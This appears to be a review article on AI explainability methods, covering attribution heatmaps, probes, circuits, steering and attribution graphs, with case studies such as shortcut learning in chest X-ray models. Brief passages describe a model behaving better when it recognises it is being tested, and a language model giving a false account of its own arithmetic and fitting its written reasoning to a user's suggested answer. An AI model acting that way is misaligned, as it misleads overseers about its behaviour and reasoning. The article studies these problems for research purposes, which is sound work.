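# What explainability methods have achieved: knowledge of how AI models work, safety uses, and limits for individual users

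## What explainability methods are and how their results are judged

Explainability methods, which many researchers call interpretability methods, are techniques for finding out why an AI model produces the outputs it does. Some relate an output to the parts of the input that influenced it. Others examine the numbers the model computes between input and output. These methods are needed because nobody writes down the rules by which a neural network detects a tumour or finishes a sentence. Engineers choose a training procedure, which adjusts millions or billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the outputs are good enough. People therefore decide how a model learns but have much less say over what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field.

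Testing a model's outputs can miss problems. Two models can give the same answers throughout a test even though one relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is unrelated to the task. A model may also behave better during a test than in ordinary use. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's internal recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested. In both cases, the outputs look fine until conditions change, so any earlier warning has to come from evidence other than the outputs.

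### From input to output

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them using its weights, and passes on a new list. An activation is the list that a model computes at one layer for one piece of input. In a language model, the piece of input is a token, which is a word or part of a word. In an image model, it may be a small patch of the picture.

In older networks each layer's list replaces the one before. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, keeps a running total instead. The model turns each token into a list of numbers, often several thousand long, and every layer reads that list, computes something and adds the result back in. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives the rule in one line:

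*h*ₙ = *h*ₙ₋₁ + *F*ₙ(*h*ₙ₋₁)

Here *h*ₙ is the stream after layer *n*, and *F*ₙ is what that layer computes. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026) explains that each layer makes two additions. An attention block adds information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward block processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the total into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software picks one token, and the whole computation runs again for the next token.

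Because each layer adds its output to the stream, researchers can see what each one contributed. For example, if a stream of two numbers starts as (1, 0), layer one adds (0, 2) and layer two adds (−1, 1), the total is (0, 3). Researchers can also add or subtract something partway through and observe the output. However, the sum doesn't establish what caused what, because layer two's input includes layer one's output. If layer one were removed, layer two would probably compute something different.

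Nobody can simply read the numbers inside a model, because most of these numbers, or neurons, do not stand for a single concept. A neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, apparently because networks represent more concepts than they have neurons. A concept usually corresponds to a direction, meaning a pattern of proportions across many neurons. Much of explainability research consists of looking for these directions.

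### The methods

Attribution gives each part of the input a score for how much it contributed to the output. For images, the result is usually a heatmap, a coloured overlay on the picture. A common method calculates how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. This takes little compute, but it shows only which parts of the input influenced the output, not how the model used them. Barez and colleagues also caution that different attribution methods can produce quite different maps for the same prediction, and that some produce maps that hardly depend on the model's weights.

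A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read one property from a model's activations. For example, to build a probe for past tense, the researcher runs a few thousand labelled sentences through the model, saves the activations from one layer, and fits a simple formula that separates the past-tense sentences from the others. If the formula also works on new sentences, the activations contain that information. The researcher has to think of the property first and find labelled examples of it.

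Researchers using a sparse autoencoder do not need to name the property in advance. They train this second network to represent each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, sometimes with millions of entries, and then to rebuild the original activation from those few. Each feature is meant to be a pattern in the activations that corresponds to a recognisable concept. The autoencoder does not name the features, so a person or another language model has to look at the texts on which a feature is strongest and guess what they have in common. Some features that look meaningful play no part in producing the model's output.

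A circuit is a set of connected components inside a model that together carry out one task. To find one, researchers pick a narrow behaviour, such as choosing the right name to complete a sentence, disable or swap components to see which ones matter, and trace the connections among those. The resulting diagram may cover only part of the computation. Most current techniques also explain only the choice of a single token, which is much less than explaining a conversation.

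Steering and ablation are interventions. Steering means adding a chosen direction to the activations to change the model's behaviour. The activations *h* become *h* + *αd*, where *d* is the direction and *α* sets the strength. A simple way to compute *d* is to take the average activations over texts that have some property and subtract the average over texts that lack it. Ablation means removing a component or direction to see what the model can no longer do. Both methods can be used to control a model and to check what other methods seem to have found.

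The newest of these tools, the activation verbalizer, is a language model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language. Researchers train verbalizers in two main ways. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), they insert activations into marked places in a prompt, followed by a question. They train on questions whose answers they already know, such as questions about the text the activations came from. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026), Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues train without known answers. One copy of the model describes an activation, a second copy tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone, and training rewards descriptions that make the reconstruction accurate. Their systems scored 0.6 to 0.8 on a scale where 0 is no better than always guessing the average activation and 1 is perfect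 reconstruction.

Verbalizers are by far the easiest of these methods to read, which also makes them risky. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found descriptions that were usually on the right theme but included plainly false details about the input. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) describes the opposite fault, where a fine-tuned oracle fails to report one particular concept.

### Who might benefit

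Researchers want to know how models work, and they value a correct explanation even if nobody acts on it. Some also hope to learn from the models, because a network that plays chess or Go may have found solutions that its developers never anticipated.

Developers have a more pressing need, which is to find faults, repair them and decide whether a system is fit for release. How much explainability has helped them is disputed, and the answer depends on the date. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wrote as a supporter of the field that he still had no safety success story. Sixteen months later Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reported that Anthropic's interpretability team had turned from the long-term aim of fully understanding neural networks towards work that should affect safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. He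 explained that models now do more of their reasoning without writing it out, and that investigations of misbehaviour often depend on the model's internal processes. The change shows that a leading developer sees a use for the methods, but it doesn't show that they work.

Individuals, such as a doctor who reads a scan with AI advice or an applicant rejected by a bank's model, need an explanation that is correct, relevant to something they can do, and understandable, usually in a few minutes and without training. A radiologist, for example, wants to know whether a diagnosis rests on clinically relevant features, which a list of influential pixels does not show.

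*Position: Explain to Question not to Justify* (2024) describes two research cultures along roughly these lines, one that writes explanations for a model's final users and one that uses them to validate and question the model. It argues that the validation culture has received relatively little attention. Yet few papers test their explanations with people, as *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (2025) found. The papers without human tests mostly reported how well the algorithm performed, sometimes with a few sample explanations, and many implied that the explanations were intuitively obvious.

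### Four tests

The intuitive appeal of an explanation is weak evidence that it is correct. In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found that standard analysis methods identified regions of its brain that appeared to respond to human emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on a language model with random weights, which had learned nothing. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews, and a simple probe on its activations could still predict, with some success, which reviews were favourable.

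Explainability results therefore need harder questions than whether they look right. Four are especially useful:

1. Does changing the supposed cause change the behaviour?
2. Did the method find something its users did not already know?
3. Did it beat a simpler baseline?
4. Did anyone change a real system or decision because of it?

The question about causes tests faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation describes the process that produced the output. An explanation can be convincing without being faithful. Suppose an insurer uses a language model to sort incoming emails into urgent and routine. A researcher trains a probe for anger on the activations of a middle layer, and it correctly distinguishes angry emails from calm ones 96% of the time. The emails with high anger scores are mostly the ones the model marks urgent, so the researcher concludes that the model detects anger and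 puts angry customers first. Most managers would accept this explanation, and it rests on evidence from inside the model, but that evidence doesn't show that the model uses anger to decide which emails are urgent.

The researcher then ablates the anger direction. The probe's accuracy falls to chance, but 990 of 1,000 emails keep their label. When she adds the direction to calm emails, they are still labelled routine. The activations contain information about anger, but the model does not use it to sort the emails. She notices in the files that angry customers tend to write when a deadline is close, so she finds a direction for deadlines and ablates that. Of the 300 urgent emails, 260 become routine. When she adds the deadline direction to routine emails, most become urgent.

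She needed both interventions because when an ablation changes nothing, the component may be irrelevant, or another pathway may have taken over its work (the "hydra effect"). Adding the direction helps distinguish these cases, since a backup pathway can compensate for the removal of a real cause but should not block the effect of adding it. A large change can also mislead, because almost any sufficiently rough intervention will disrupt a model. Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) therefore ask, in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, that an intervention produce the predicted change and leave unrelated behaviour intact. Comparing the result with the effect of removing a random direction of the same size also helps.

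The insurer can still use the anger probe to direct angry customers to experienced staff, whatever the model itself uses for sorting. For this purpose, the probe's output only needs to correlate reliably with anger, but that correlation may not hold if circumstances change.

Novel findings matter because a researcher who already knows the answer can pick a feature that fits and give it the expected name. The strictest check is a blind test, in which one team plants something in a model and another team has to find it without being told what it is. Tests with known answers are also useful, because there is no reason to trust a method's new findings if it cannot recover known ones.

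A baseline is the simpler method against which researchers compare an explainability method. Orgad and colleagues complain that the field has been "grading on a curve", comparing its methods only with each other, when a developer could often just reword the prompt or train the model a little further. Google DeepMind's interpretability team reached a similar view, partly because of its own disappointing results. In *A pragmatic vision for interpretability*, the team describes sparse autoencoders as powerful for discovering the unexpected, but recommends building a dataset when researchers already know what they want to study. It also recommends starting with methods that take little effort, such as reading the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its answer. Whether a method is a baseline depends on what it is compared with. For example, a probe is the baseline when researchers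 evaluate a sparse autoencoder, but it is the explainability method under evaluation when they compare it with reading the model's outputs.

Practical consequences are the hardest to establish. Orgad and colleagues count a decision as an action only if people would not have made it without the insight, and no one can observe what they would have decided otherwise. Many papers do not propose an action at all. For 21.8% of the submissions to a 2025 workshop on this subject, at least one reviewer complained that the work was not actionable enough.

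Evaluations of explanations for individual users need to check whether decisions improved, because an explanation can also make them worse. For example, it may persuade a doctor to follow a model's wrong advice, which researchers call over-reliance. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) cites a growing number of studies that found no correlation between the presence of explanations and how well people and AI performed together.

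## Heatmaps that exposed shortcuts in image and medical models

Explainability research had its first clear success with heatmaps, which exposed image models that reached the right answers from irrelevant cues. Researchers call these models Clever Hans predictors, after a horse that appeared to do arithmetic but was watching his trainer's reactions. Ordinary testing rarely catches them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out that developers usually split a single dataset into training and test sets, so a misleading cue tends to appear in both.

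### Relevance propagation and the horse photographs

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a method called layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It divides a model's score for one answer, such as "horse", among the parts of the input. The calculation starts at the output and works backwards. At each layer, a neuron's share of the score goes to the neurons that fed it, in proportion to what each contributed:

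*R*ᵢ = Σⱼ (*z*ᵢⱼ / Σₖ *z*ₖⱼ) *R*ⱼ

Here *R*ⱼ is the share that neuron *j* holds, and *z*ᵢⱼ is what neuron *i* contributed to neuron *j*, usually its activation times the weight between them. Nothing gets lost on the way, so the shares of all the pixels add up to the original score. This is the conservation rule:

Σₚ *R*ₚ = *f*(*x*)

Suppose a tiny network has two inputs. The first, the brightness of a caption in the corner of a photograph, is 1. The second, a measure of how horse-like the middle of the photograph looks, is 2. Neuron A multiplies the first input by 3 and the second by 0.5, then adds the results to get 3 + 1 = 4. Neuron B multiplies them by 1 and 0.5 and gets 1 + 1 = 2. The output doubles A and adds B, so the score for "horse" is 8 + 2 = 10.

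Going backwards, A receives 8 of the 10 points and B receives 2. Three quarters of A's value came from the caption, so the caption gets 6 of A's points and the horse shape gets 2. B's value came equally from both inputs, so each gets 1 point. The caption ends up with 7 points and the horse shape with 3, so a heatmap would colour the caption more strongly. Deleting the caption would lower the score by exactly 7, but only because this network is so simple. Neurons in real networks can switch off when their input changes, so the effect of deleting an input may be quite different from its share of the points.

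Lapuschkin and colleagues compared a neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older design. Both did very well on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs. On horse pictures, the neural network's heatmaps highlighted the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier's heatmaps highlighted the lower left corner, where about a fifth of the horse pictures had a tag naming the photograph's source. Nobody had noticed the tags, since people rarely look through a whole dataset.

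Guided by the heatmap, the researchers then cut the tag out of the pictures. This greatly weakened the Fisher vector classifier's score for "horse" and left the neural network's almost unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier's answer changed from car to horse. These edits established that the tag caused the classifier to answer "horse".

Someone still had to look at the heatmaps one by one, so the same team developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy) to search a whole dataset. The software computes a heatmap for every picture in a class, shrinks the heatmaps to the same size and groups similar ones using spectral clustering. This method links similar heatmaps and looks for sets with many links inside and few to the outside. A jump in a series of numbers from this calculation, called the eigengap, indicates how many well-separated groups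 there are. A person then inspects the groups and decides whether each reflects a sensible strategy by the model.

For the horse pictures, SpRAy produced four groups. One centred on the horse and rider, one on hurdles and other riding equipment, and two on the source tag, which sits in different places in portrait and landscape pictures. SpRAy also found a fault in the neural network, which had previously seemed sound. The network accepts only square images, so software pads the borders of the others. On aeroplane pictures the padding was mostly plain blue, and the network had learned to treat it as a sign of an aeroplane. Changing the padding strongly affected the output. The researchers had missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand, so the aeroplane finding is better evidence for the method than the horse finding.

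### Chest X-rays

In 2020, researchers were publishing models that seemed to detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with very high accuracy. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) investigated what such models had learned. DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* that the team had to build its own versions, because the original researchers had released instructions for making their models but not the trained models.

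The design had an obvious weakness because its positive and negative images came from different sources. In the team's replica, 408 positive X-rays came from a public collection of figures from scientific papers and websites, and 112,120 negative ones came from a single American hospital. Any consistent difference between the two sources would therefore predict the diagnosis perfectly. The team also assembled a second dataset from one region of Spain, expecting fewer such differences between its positive and negative images.

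DeGrave and colleagues measured performance as the probability that a model ranks a random positive image above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5. Models trained on either dataset scored above 0.99 on new images from that same dataset. On images from the other dataset, scores fell to 0.70 for models trained on one and 0.76 for models trained on the other. Simpler models did no better, and scores did not improve when the researchers counted as positive only those Spanish X-rays on which a radiologist had seen signs of the disease.

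Heatmaps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows drawn on the image, the image edges and the shoulders. To test these cues, the team swapped the side markers between two X-rays, one from a COVID-19-negative patient and one from a positive patient. The model's predicted probability of COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50% for the negative patient. It fell only from nearly 100% to 98.8% for the positive patient, so the marker was not the model's only cue. As a control, the team swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size in each image, and no more than four had a larger effect. Moving the shoulders to the top corners of a negative X-ray also raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, because positive patients tended to appear in that position.

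Testing on outside images had already largely revealed the drop in accuracy, but the heatmaps were still useful because that testing did not identify the cues behind it. Outside testing can also overstate how well a model works. The difference in patients' positions existed in both datasets, so a model could use it and still score well at a new hospital. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of their models' performance came from real signs of disease. They inferred this from several experiments because they could not measure the proportion directly.

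The practical result was mostly advice about data. DeGrave and Janizek recommended that every hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, and that clinicians help design the collection. Others built tools to check the data before training. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* describes free software that screens large collections and suggests images for manual review. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each look for one kind of shortcut. These networks found differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images in COVIDx, a dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Neither tool depends on heatmaps, and a dedicated test is often simpler once researchers know which shortcut to look for.

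### Shortcuts in shared models, and repairs

Developers now often start from a foundation model, a large model whose activations many smaller models reuse. A shortcut in the foundation model can then spread to all of them. In *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024) looked for such shortcuts in models trained without task-specific labels. One was PubMedCLIP, which had learned by matching medical images with their captions. The team used its activations to train a COVID-19 classifier, which was 88.6% accurate. But on the public collection that DeGrave and colleagues had also used, the classifier wrongly flagged 40% of the negative images (10 of only 25).

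To find the cause, they used an extension of LRP that explains why a model treats two images as similar. It divides the similarity score among pairs of patches, one from each image. For two COVID-positive X-rays, the similarity came from printed annotations in both. CLIP, the general-purpose model behind PubMedCLIP, had a related fault. It matched pictures of garbage trucks by a logo in the corner. When the team put the logo on every truck picture, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 80.5%.

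By then, researchers knew that image models might rely on text in the images. A model for spotting defective factory products had a less visible fault. It relied partly on high frequencies, the finest variations between neighbouring pixels. An ordinary heatmap showed only some unexplained relevance in the background, so the researchers had to rewrite the image as a sum of frequencies and calculate relevance for those. When they then switched to resizing software that smooths images, the picture quality improved, but the share of defects the model missed rose from 4% to 26%.

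Kauffmann and colleagues used both findings to repair the models. In CLIP, they removed the parts of an early layer that responded most to text, and accuracy on the trucks with logos returned to 85.0%. The factory model's F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, had fallen from 0.92 to 0.80 with the new software. Blurring every image before analysing it raised the score to 0.93. The researchers reported no repair for PubMedCLIP, the medical model.

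More recent work tries to repair the training data. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) extends an existing technique. Software alters images until the model changes its answer, a teacher judges whether the alteration should have mattered, and the model trains on the corrected examples. *Revisiting Explainable AI through Model-Independent Concept Dictionaries* (2026) breaks images into visual elements, removes those that overlap most with a watermark and retrains on the rest. The experiment uses a mask that already marks the watermark's position, so it tests the repair but not whether anyone would have found the problem. The paper still calls reducing a model's reliance on shortcuts an open challenge.

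*Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) discusses a benchmark of 20 models for tissue images, several of which grouped the images more by medical centre than by biology. Erasing the signs that identify a hospital may remove useful medical information along with the shortcut, because hospitals also differ in how ill their patients are. As with the insurer's anger probe, a model may not use those signs at all.

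### Heatmaps that barely depend on the model

Lapuschkin and DeGrave both checked their heatmaps by editing images. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had already shown why this is necessary in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They replaced the weights of trained image models with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards. This destroys what the model has learned, so a heatmap that explains the model should change completely. Heatmaps from two popular methods, Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM, did not change at all. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without a trained model. Plain gradients, which measure how the output responds to tiny changes in each pixel, passed the test.

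Other methods gave mixed results. Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a reference image and the actual one, still showed the outline of a bird after much of the network was randomized, although the positive and negative scores were scrambled. The outline remained because the method multiplies gradients by pixel values. LRP has a similar weakness, since its basic version amounts to the same multiplication in simple networks. In the caption example, multiplying the gradients 7 and 1.5 by the inputs 1 and 2 gives the shares of 7 and 3. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) confirmed that LRP heatmaps kept the structure of a bird after several blocks of layers were given random weights, and proposed a variant that removed much of that structure.

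*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objected that the test's outcome depends on the task. When each image contained more than one object and only one determined the label, even Guided Backpropagation passed. The original test may therefore have been too harsh on some methods, but a heatmap that neatly outlines a bird is still poor evidence that the model recognises birds.

### Shortcuts nobody suspected

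The researchers studying the horse and X-ray models could recognise a shortcut when a heatmap highlighted it. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) examined what happens when users don't know what to look for. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images, and kept the models that had clearly learned the shortcut. For comparison, they also trained models that didn't rely on it.

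On hand X-rays with the tag, the faulty models' heatmaps scored between 0.65 and 0.81 for similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag. But the sound models' heatmaps scored between 0.46 and 0.61, so they also highlighted the tag, even though it had no influence on those models' answers. The blurred background was hard to detect even for someone who knew about it. No heatmap could mark the tag if the available images did not contain it.

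The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Without explanations, the median rating for a faulty model was 4. With any of three kinds of explanation, it fell to 3, the middle of the scale. When the researchers warned participants about possible shortcuts, only one method brought the median down to 2. That method measures a model's reliance on concepts the user names in advance, so it is of little use for finding a shortcut nobody has thought of.

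*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputed the general conclusion and argued that some explanations may detect unknown shortcuts. The aeroplane padding, which nobody had suspected, supports this view. But the researchers in that case had the whole dataset, including the images with the cue, and software that grouped the heatmaps. A developer who checks a few heatmaps by eye is much less likely to find such a shortcut.

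### What attribution cannot guarantee

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved a more general limit in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022). It applies to methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the difference between the model's output for a given input and its average output for some reference inputs. It is linear if, whenever a model adds up separate effects of its input features, each feature gets the score it would have received alone. Integrated Gradients and SHAP, another very common method, have both properties.

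Suppose two models each have a single input, the brightness of a watermark, which is 1 in the actual image and 0 in the reference image. In the first model, the output rises from 0 to 5 as brightness increases to 0.5, then stays at 5. In the second, it rises steadily and reaches 5 at a brightness of 1. Completeness requires the method to give the watermark a score of 5 in both cases, even though slightly dimming the watermark would lower only the second model's output.

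The theorem extends this to models with many inputs. It assumes that the input can vary continuously around its current value, that the reference inputs include values further away, and that the type of model is flexible enough to combine any local behaviour with straight-line behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size usually meet these conditions. When they do, for any two local behaviours a user wants to tell apart, two models can differ in exactly that respect and still receive the same score, so a test based on the score alone cannot be guaranteed to beat random guessing. This also applies to the X-ray heatmaps, because DeGrave and colleagues used a version of Integrated Gradients with many reference images.

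This is a worst-case result, and the methods might do better in practice. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore tested them on trained networks, where Integrated Gradients and SHAP performed close to random guessing. On images, the simpler methods they tried did too. However, they tested individual pixels, which may be harder than testing a whole watermark. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) later proved a different limit for strongly correlated inputs, such as the tag and the horse. The order of importance of such inputs can be reversed between equally good models, so no complete ranking can be both faithful to each model and stable across them.

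Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a much simpler test, which is to change the feature in question many times and see how the output responds. Swapping the markers on the X-rays was a test of this kind. Such tests require someone to have a cue in mind, and heatmaps are a reasonable way to find candidates. But some users stop at the heatmap. *Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project. Twenty-four had used attribution, and 26 said explainability methods had been at least moderately helpful. Eight had either not checked whether their explanations were faithful or assumed they were.

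## Circuits found inside language models

Researchers who study circuits try to work out the steps between a model's input and its output, which heatmaps don't show. They have done this almost completely for a few tiny networks and partially for some prompts in much larger ones.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. In this kind of addition, the total starts again from 0 when it reaches 113, so 100 + 50 is 37. They trained the network on 30% of all possible pairs, and it eventually got nearly all the other pairs right, so it had learned more than a list of answers.

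The network turns each number into angles. At frequency *k*, the number *a* becomes a rotation of *ka*/113 full turns, which the network stores as a sine and a cosine. It then finds the angle of the sum with identities from school trigonometry, such as this one, where *w* is 2π*k*/113:

cos(*w*(*a* + *b*)) = cos(*wa*) cos(*wb*) − sin(*wa*) sin(*wb*)

Finally, the network compares this angle with the angle of every possible answer *c*. Each answer's score is a weighted sum of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)) over five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. Each cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when the angles match.

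For the sum 100 + 50 modulo 113, at frequency 14, the number 100 becomes 1,400/113 turns, which is 12 full turns and 44/113 of another. Full turns make no difference, which leaves 44/113. In the same way, 50 becomes 22/113 of a turn, and the two add up to 66/113. The right answer, 37, also comes to 66/113, so it scores 1.

One frequency would not be enough to separate 37, the correct answer, from 45, because 45 comes to 65/113 of a turn and scores 0.998, just below 37's score of 1. At frequency 35, however, 45 is almost half a turn from the correct angle and scores −0.99. If all five frequencies counted equally, 45 would score about 1.4 in total and 37 would score 5.

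Ablation confirmed this account. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output made the network much worse, while removing all other frequencies cut its loss, a measure of error, by 70%. The feed-forward block's activations carry the five sines and cosines in ten directions. When the team removed those directions, the network did worse than if it had given every answer the same probability.

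Knowing the circuit also helped explain grokking. For thousands of rounds of training, the network was perfect on its training pairs and poor on the rest, and then it improved abruptly at around round 10,000. Nanda and colleagues measured the five frequencies throughout training and found that the rotation circuit had begun to form at about round 1,400, a change that was not visible in test scores alone. The abrupt improvement came later, as training removed the memorised answers.

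It took a lot of manual work to analyze a network that did only one task. Rotation is also not the only solution, since changing the training settings can produce a different circuit for the same task, as *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Multiplication modulo a prime number looked much messier, but *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that this was because researchers had been using a mathematical tool suited to addition. With the right tool, they could see that the network uses logarithms to convert multiplication into addition.

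### Attribution graphs

A commercial language model is too large to take apart by hand, so in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built a substitute model with parts that are easier to interpret. Its main component is a transcoder, which resembles a sparse autoencoder but predicts what a feed-forward block will add to the residual stream instead of rebuilding an activation. It uses only a few features at a time. Ameisen and colleagues used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature can contribute to the output of its own layer and every later one. The largest version for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, had 30 million features.

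To study a prompt, the researchers copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine the tokens that each token draws information from. They also add an error term wherever the transcoder's prediction was off, so that the substitute gives exactly the same output as the original. With attention fixed, the direct effect of one feature on another is a simple product:

*A* = *a* × *w*

Here *a* is how active the earlier feature is, and *w* is the strength of its connection to the later one. If a "Texas" feature is active at 4 and its connection to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5, it contributes 2 to the "say Austin" feature's input. The later feature's input is the sum of all such contributions.

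An attribution graph is a diagram of these contributions, running from the prompt to one output token. Software removes the weakest parts, which typically cuts the number of features tenfold and reduces the explained behaviour by only 20%. Researchers then label the remaining features and group similar ones by hand. The graph describes the substitute, so it is only a hypothesis about what the original model does. Researchers test it by changing the same features in the original and looking at the output.

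### What the graphs showed

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In one example, the model was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed that it used two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, as well as a direct link from Dallas to Austin. When the researchers suppressed the Texas features and activated California features taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

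Some of these steps do not depend on the language of the prompt. When Lindsey and colleagues asked a model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, the main part of the computation used much the same features each time. When they replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" found with an English prompt, the model gave a suitable synonym in all three languages.

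When writing rhyming poems, the model sometimes chose a rhyme before it started the line, though the researchers had expected it to choose only at the end. They gave it a line about a man who saw a carrot and "had to grab it", and the model's next line ended in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there made the model write a different line ending in "habit", while changing the features at any other token had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the researchers activated features for a word of their choice, and the model ended its line with that word 70% of the time. They found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the model does not always plan or because the transcoder missed some.

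Fraser-Taliente and colleagues repeated the rabbit experiment on Claude Opus 4.6, a larger and newer model, using an activation verbalizer. The verbalizer's description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. They edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then used a second model to turn both versions back into activations and added the difference to the real activation. With strong enough steering, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the edit worked only about half the time, and some lines were odd ("that of a mouse in a house of a cat"). The researchers suggest that the plan may matter more at another layer, that it may be spread over several tokens, or that the reconstruction may be imperfect. The experiment supports the claim that the newer model also plans its rhymes, but because it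 used the same couplet, it gives little evidence of how often the model does so.

Haiku used parallel paths to add 36 and 59. One path estimated the total at about 92, while another found the last digit from a memorised table in which 6 and 9 give 5. Together they produced 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model output 98 with high confidence. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. By the same logic, suppressing the features for a number ending in 9 should have produced 92, but the model output 91, so this account is incomplete.

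The model also used the table outside arithmetic problems. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was active when the model completed a citation to volume 36 of a journal. The journal's publication year is 1959 plus the volume number, so the correct year was 1995. Replacing the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9 changed the model's answer to 1998.

When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it had added 36 and 59, it described the school method of carrying the 1, but they found no such procedure in the graph. They point out that a model learns to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but learns to add through a separate process. A model's fluent account of a calculation is therefore poor evidence of how it did the calculation.

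Written reasoning can be wrong in the same way. In another prompt, the model had to multiply 5 by the cosine of 23,423, which it cannot calculate directly. The user suggested that the answer was 4. The model wrote that the cosine was 0.8, and the graph showed it had got this number by dividing the user's answer by 5. Suppressing the features for 4 and 5 moved the output away from 0.8. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's written reasoning changed to match.

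The last finding concerns invented facts. The graphs suggested that Haiku has features for "can't answer" that are active by default in conversations with a user, and that recognising a familiar name suppresses them. Haiku answered that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but that it did not know which sport Michael Batkin plays. It named an apparently random sport for Batkin when the researchers activated its "known answer" features, and sometimes gave an uncertain reply about Jordan when they suppressed those features.

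This mechanism can fail. The model wrongly credited the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy with a famous paper, apparently because it recognised his name but had not learned which papers he wrote. Suppressing the "known answer" features strongly enough made it decline to answer. But activating the "unknown name" features did not stop it from answering about Jordan, and many of the successful interventions had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

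### How far to trust the graphs

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The published cases are the successes, and even these cover a small fraction of what the model computes. The interventions are good evidence that particular mechanisms exist, but they don't show how common those mechanisms are.

The substitute model is another source of error. Without the correction terms, the largest substitute for a small 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on only 50% of test prompts. The test was fairly hard, since it used only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. The correction terms make the outputs match, but nobody can interpret those terms, and two models can produce the same output through different computations. A cross-layer transcoder may replace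 a chain of steps with several direct links, because its features can skip layers and its training favors using few features.

The graphs also don't show why the model moved information from one token to another, because the researchers copy the attention patterns without explaining them. Some of the checks are weaker than they look, because when researchers change a feature across a range of layers, its direct effects within that range match the graph by construction. Lindsey and colleagues therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output.

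The labels given to features can also mislead. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes two features that both seemed to mean "green" and were both active when a model answered a question about the colour of grass. Suppressing the first changed the answer to "red", while suppressing the second did nothing. The second feature was about green in the numerical colour codes used on web pages, and suppressing it changed the answer to a question about those codes. Another model then had to pick the feature that would affect a given answer in each of ten small groups of similar-looking features. It did only slightly better than chance with the usual descriptions, and better, though still not well, when it was also given the later features each candidate was connected to.

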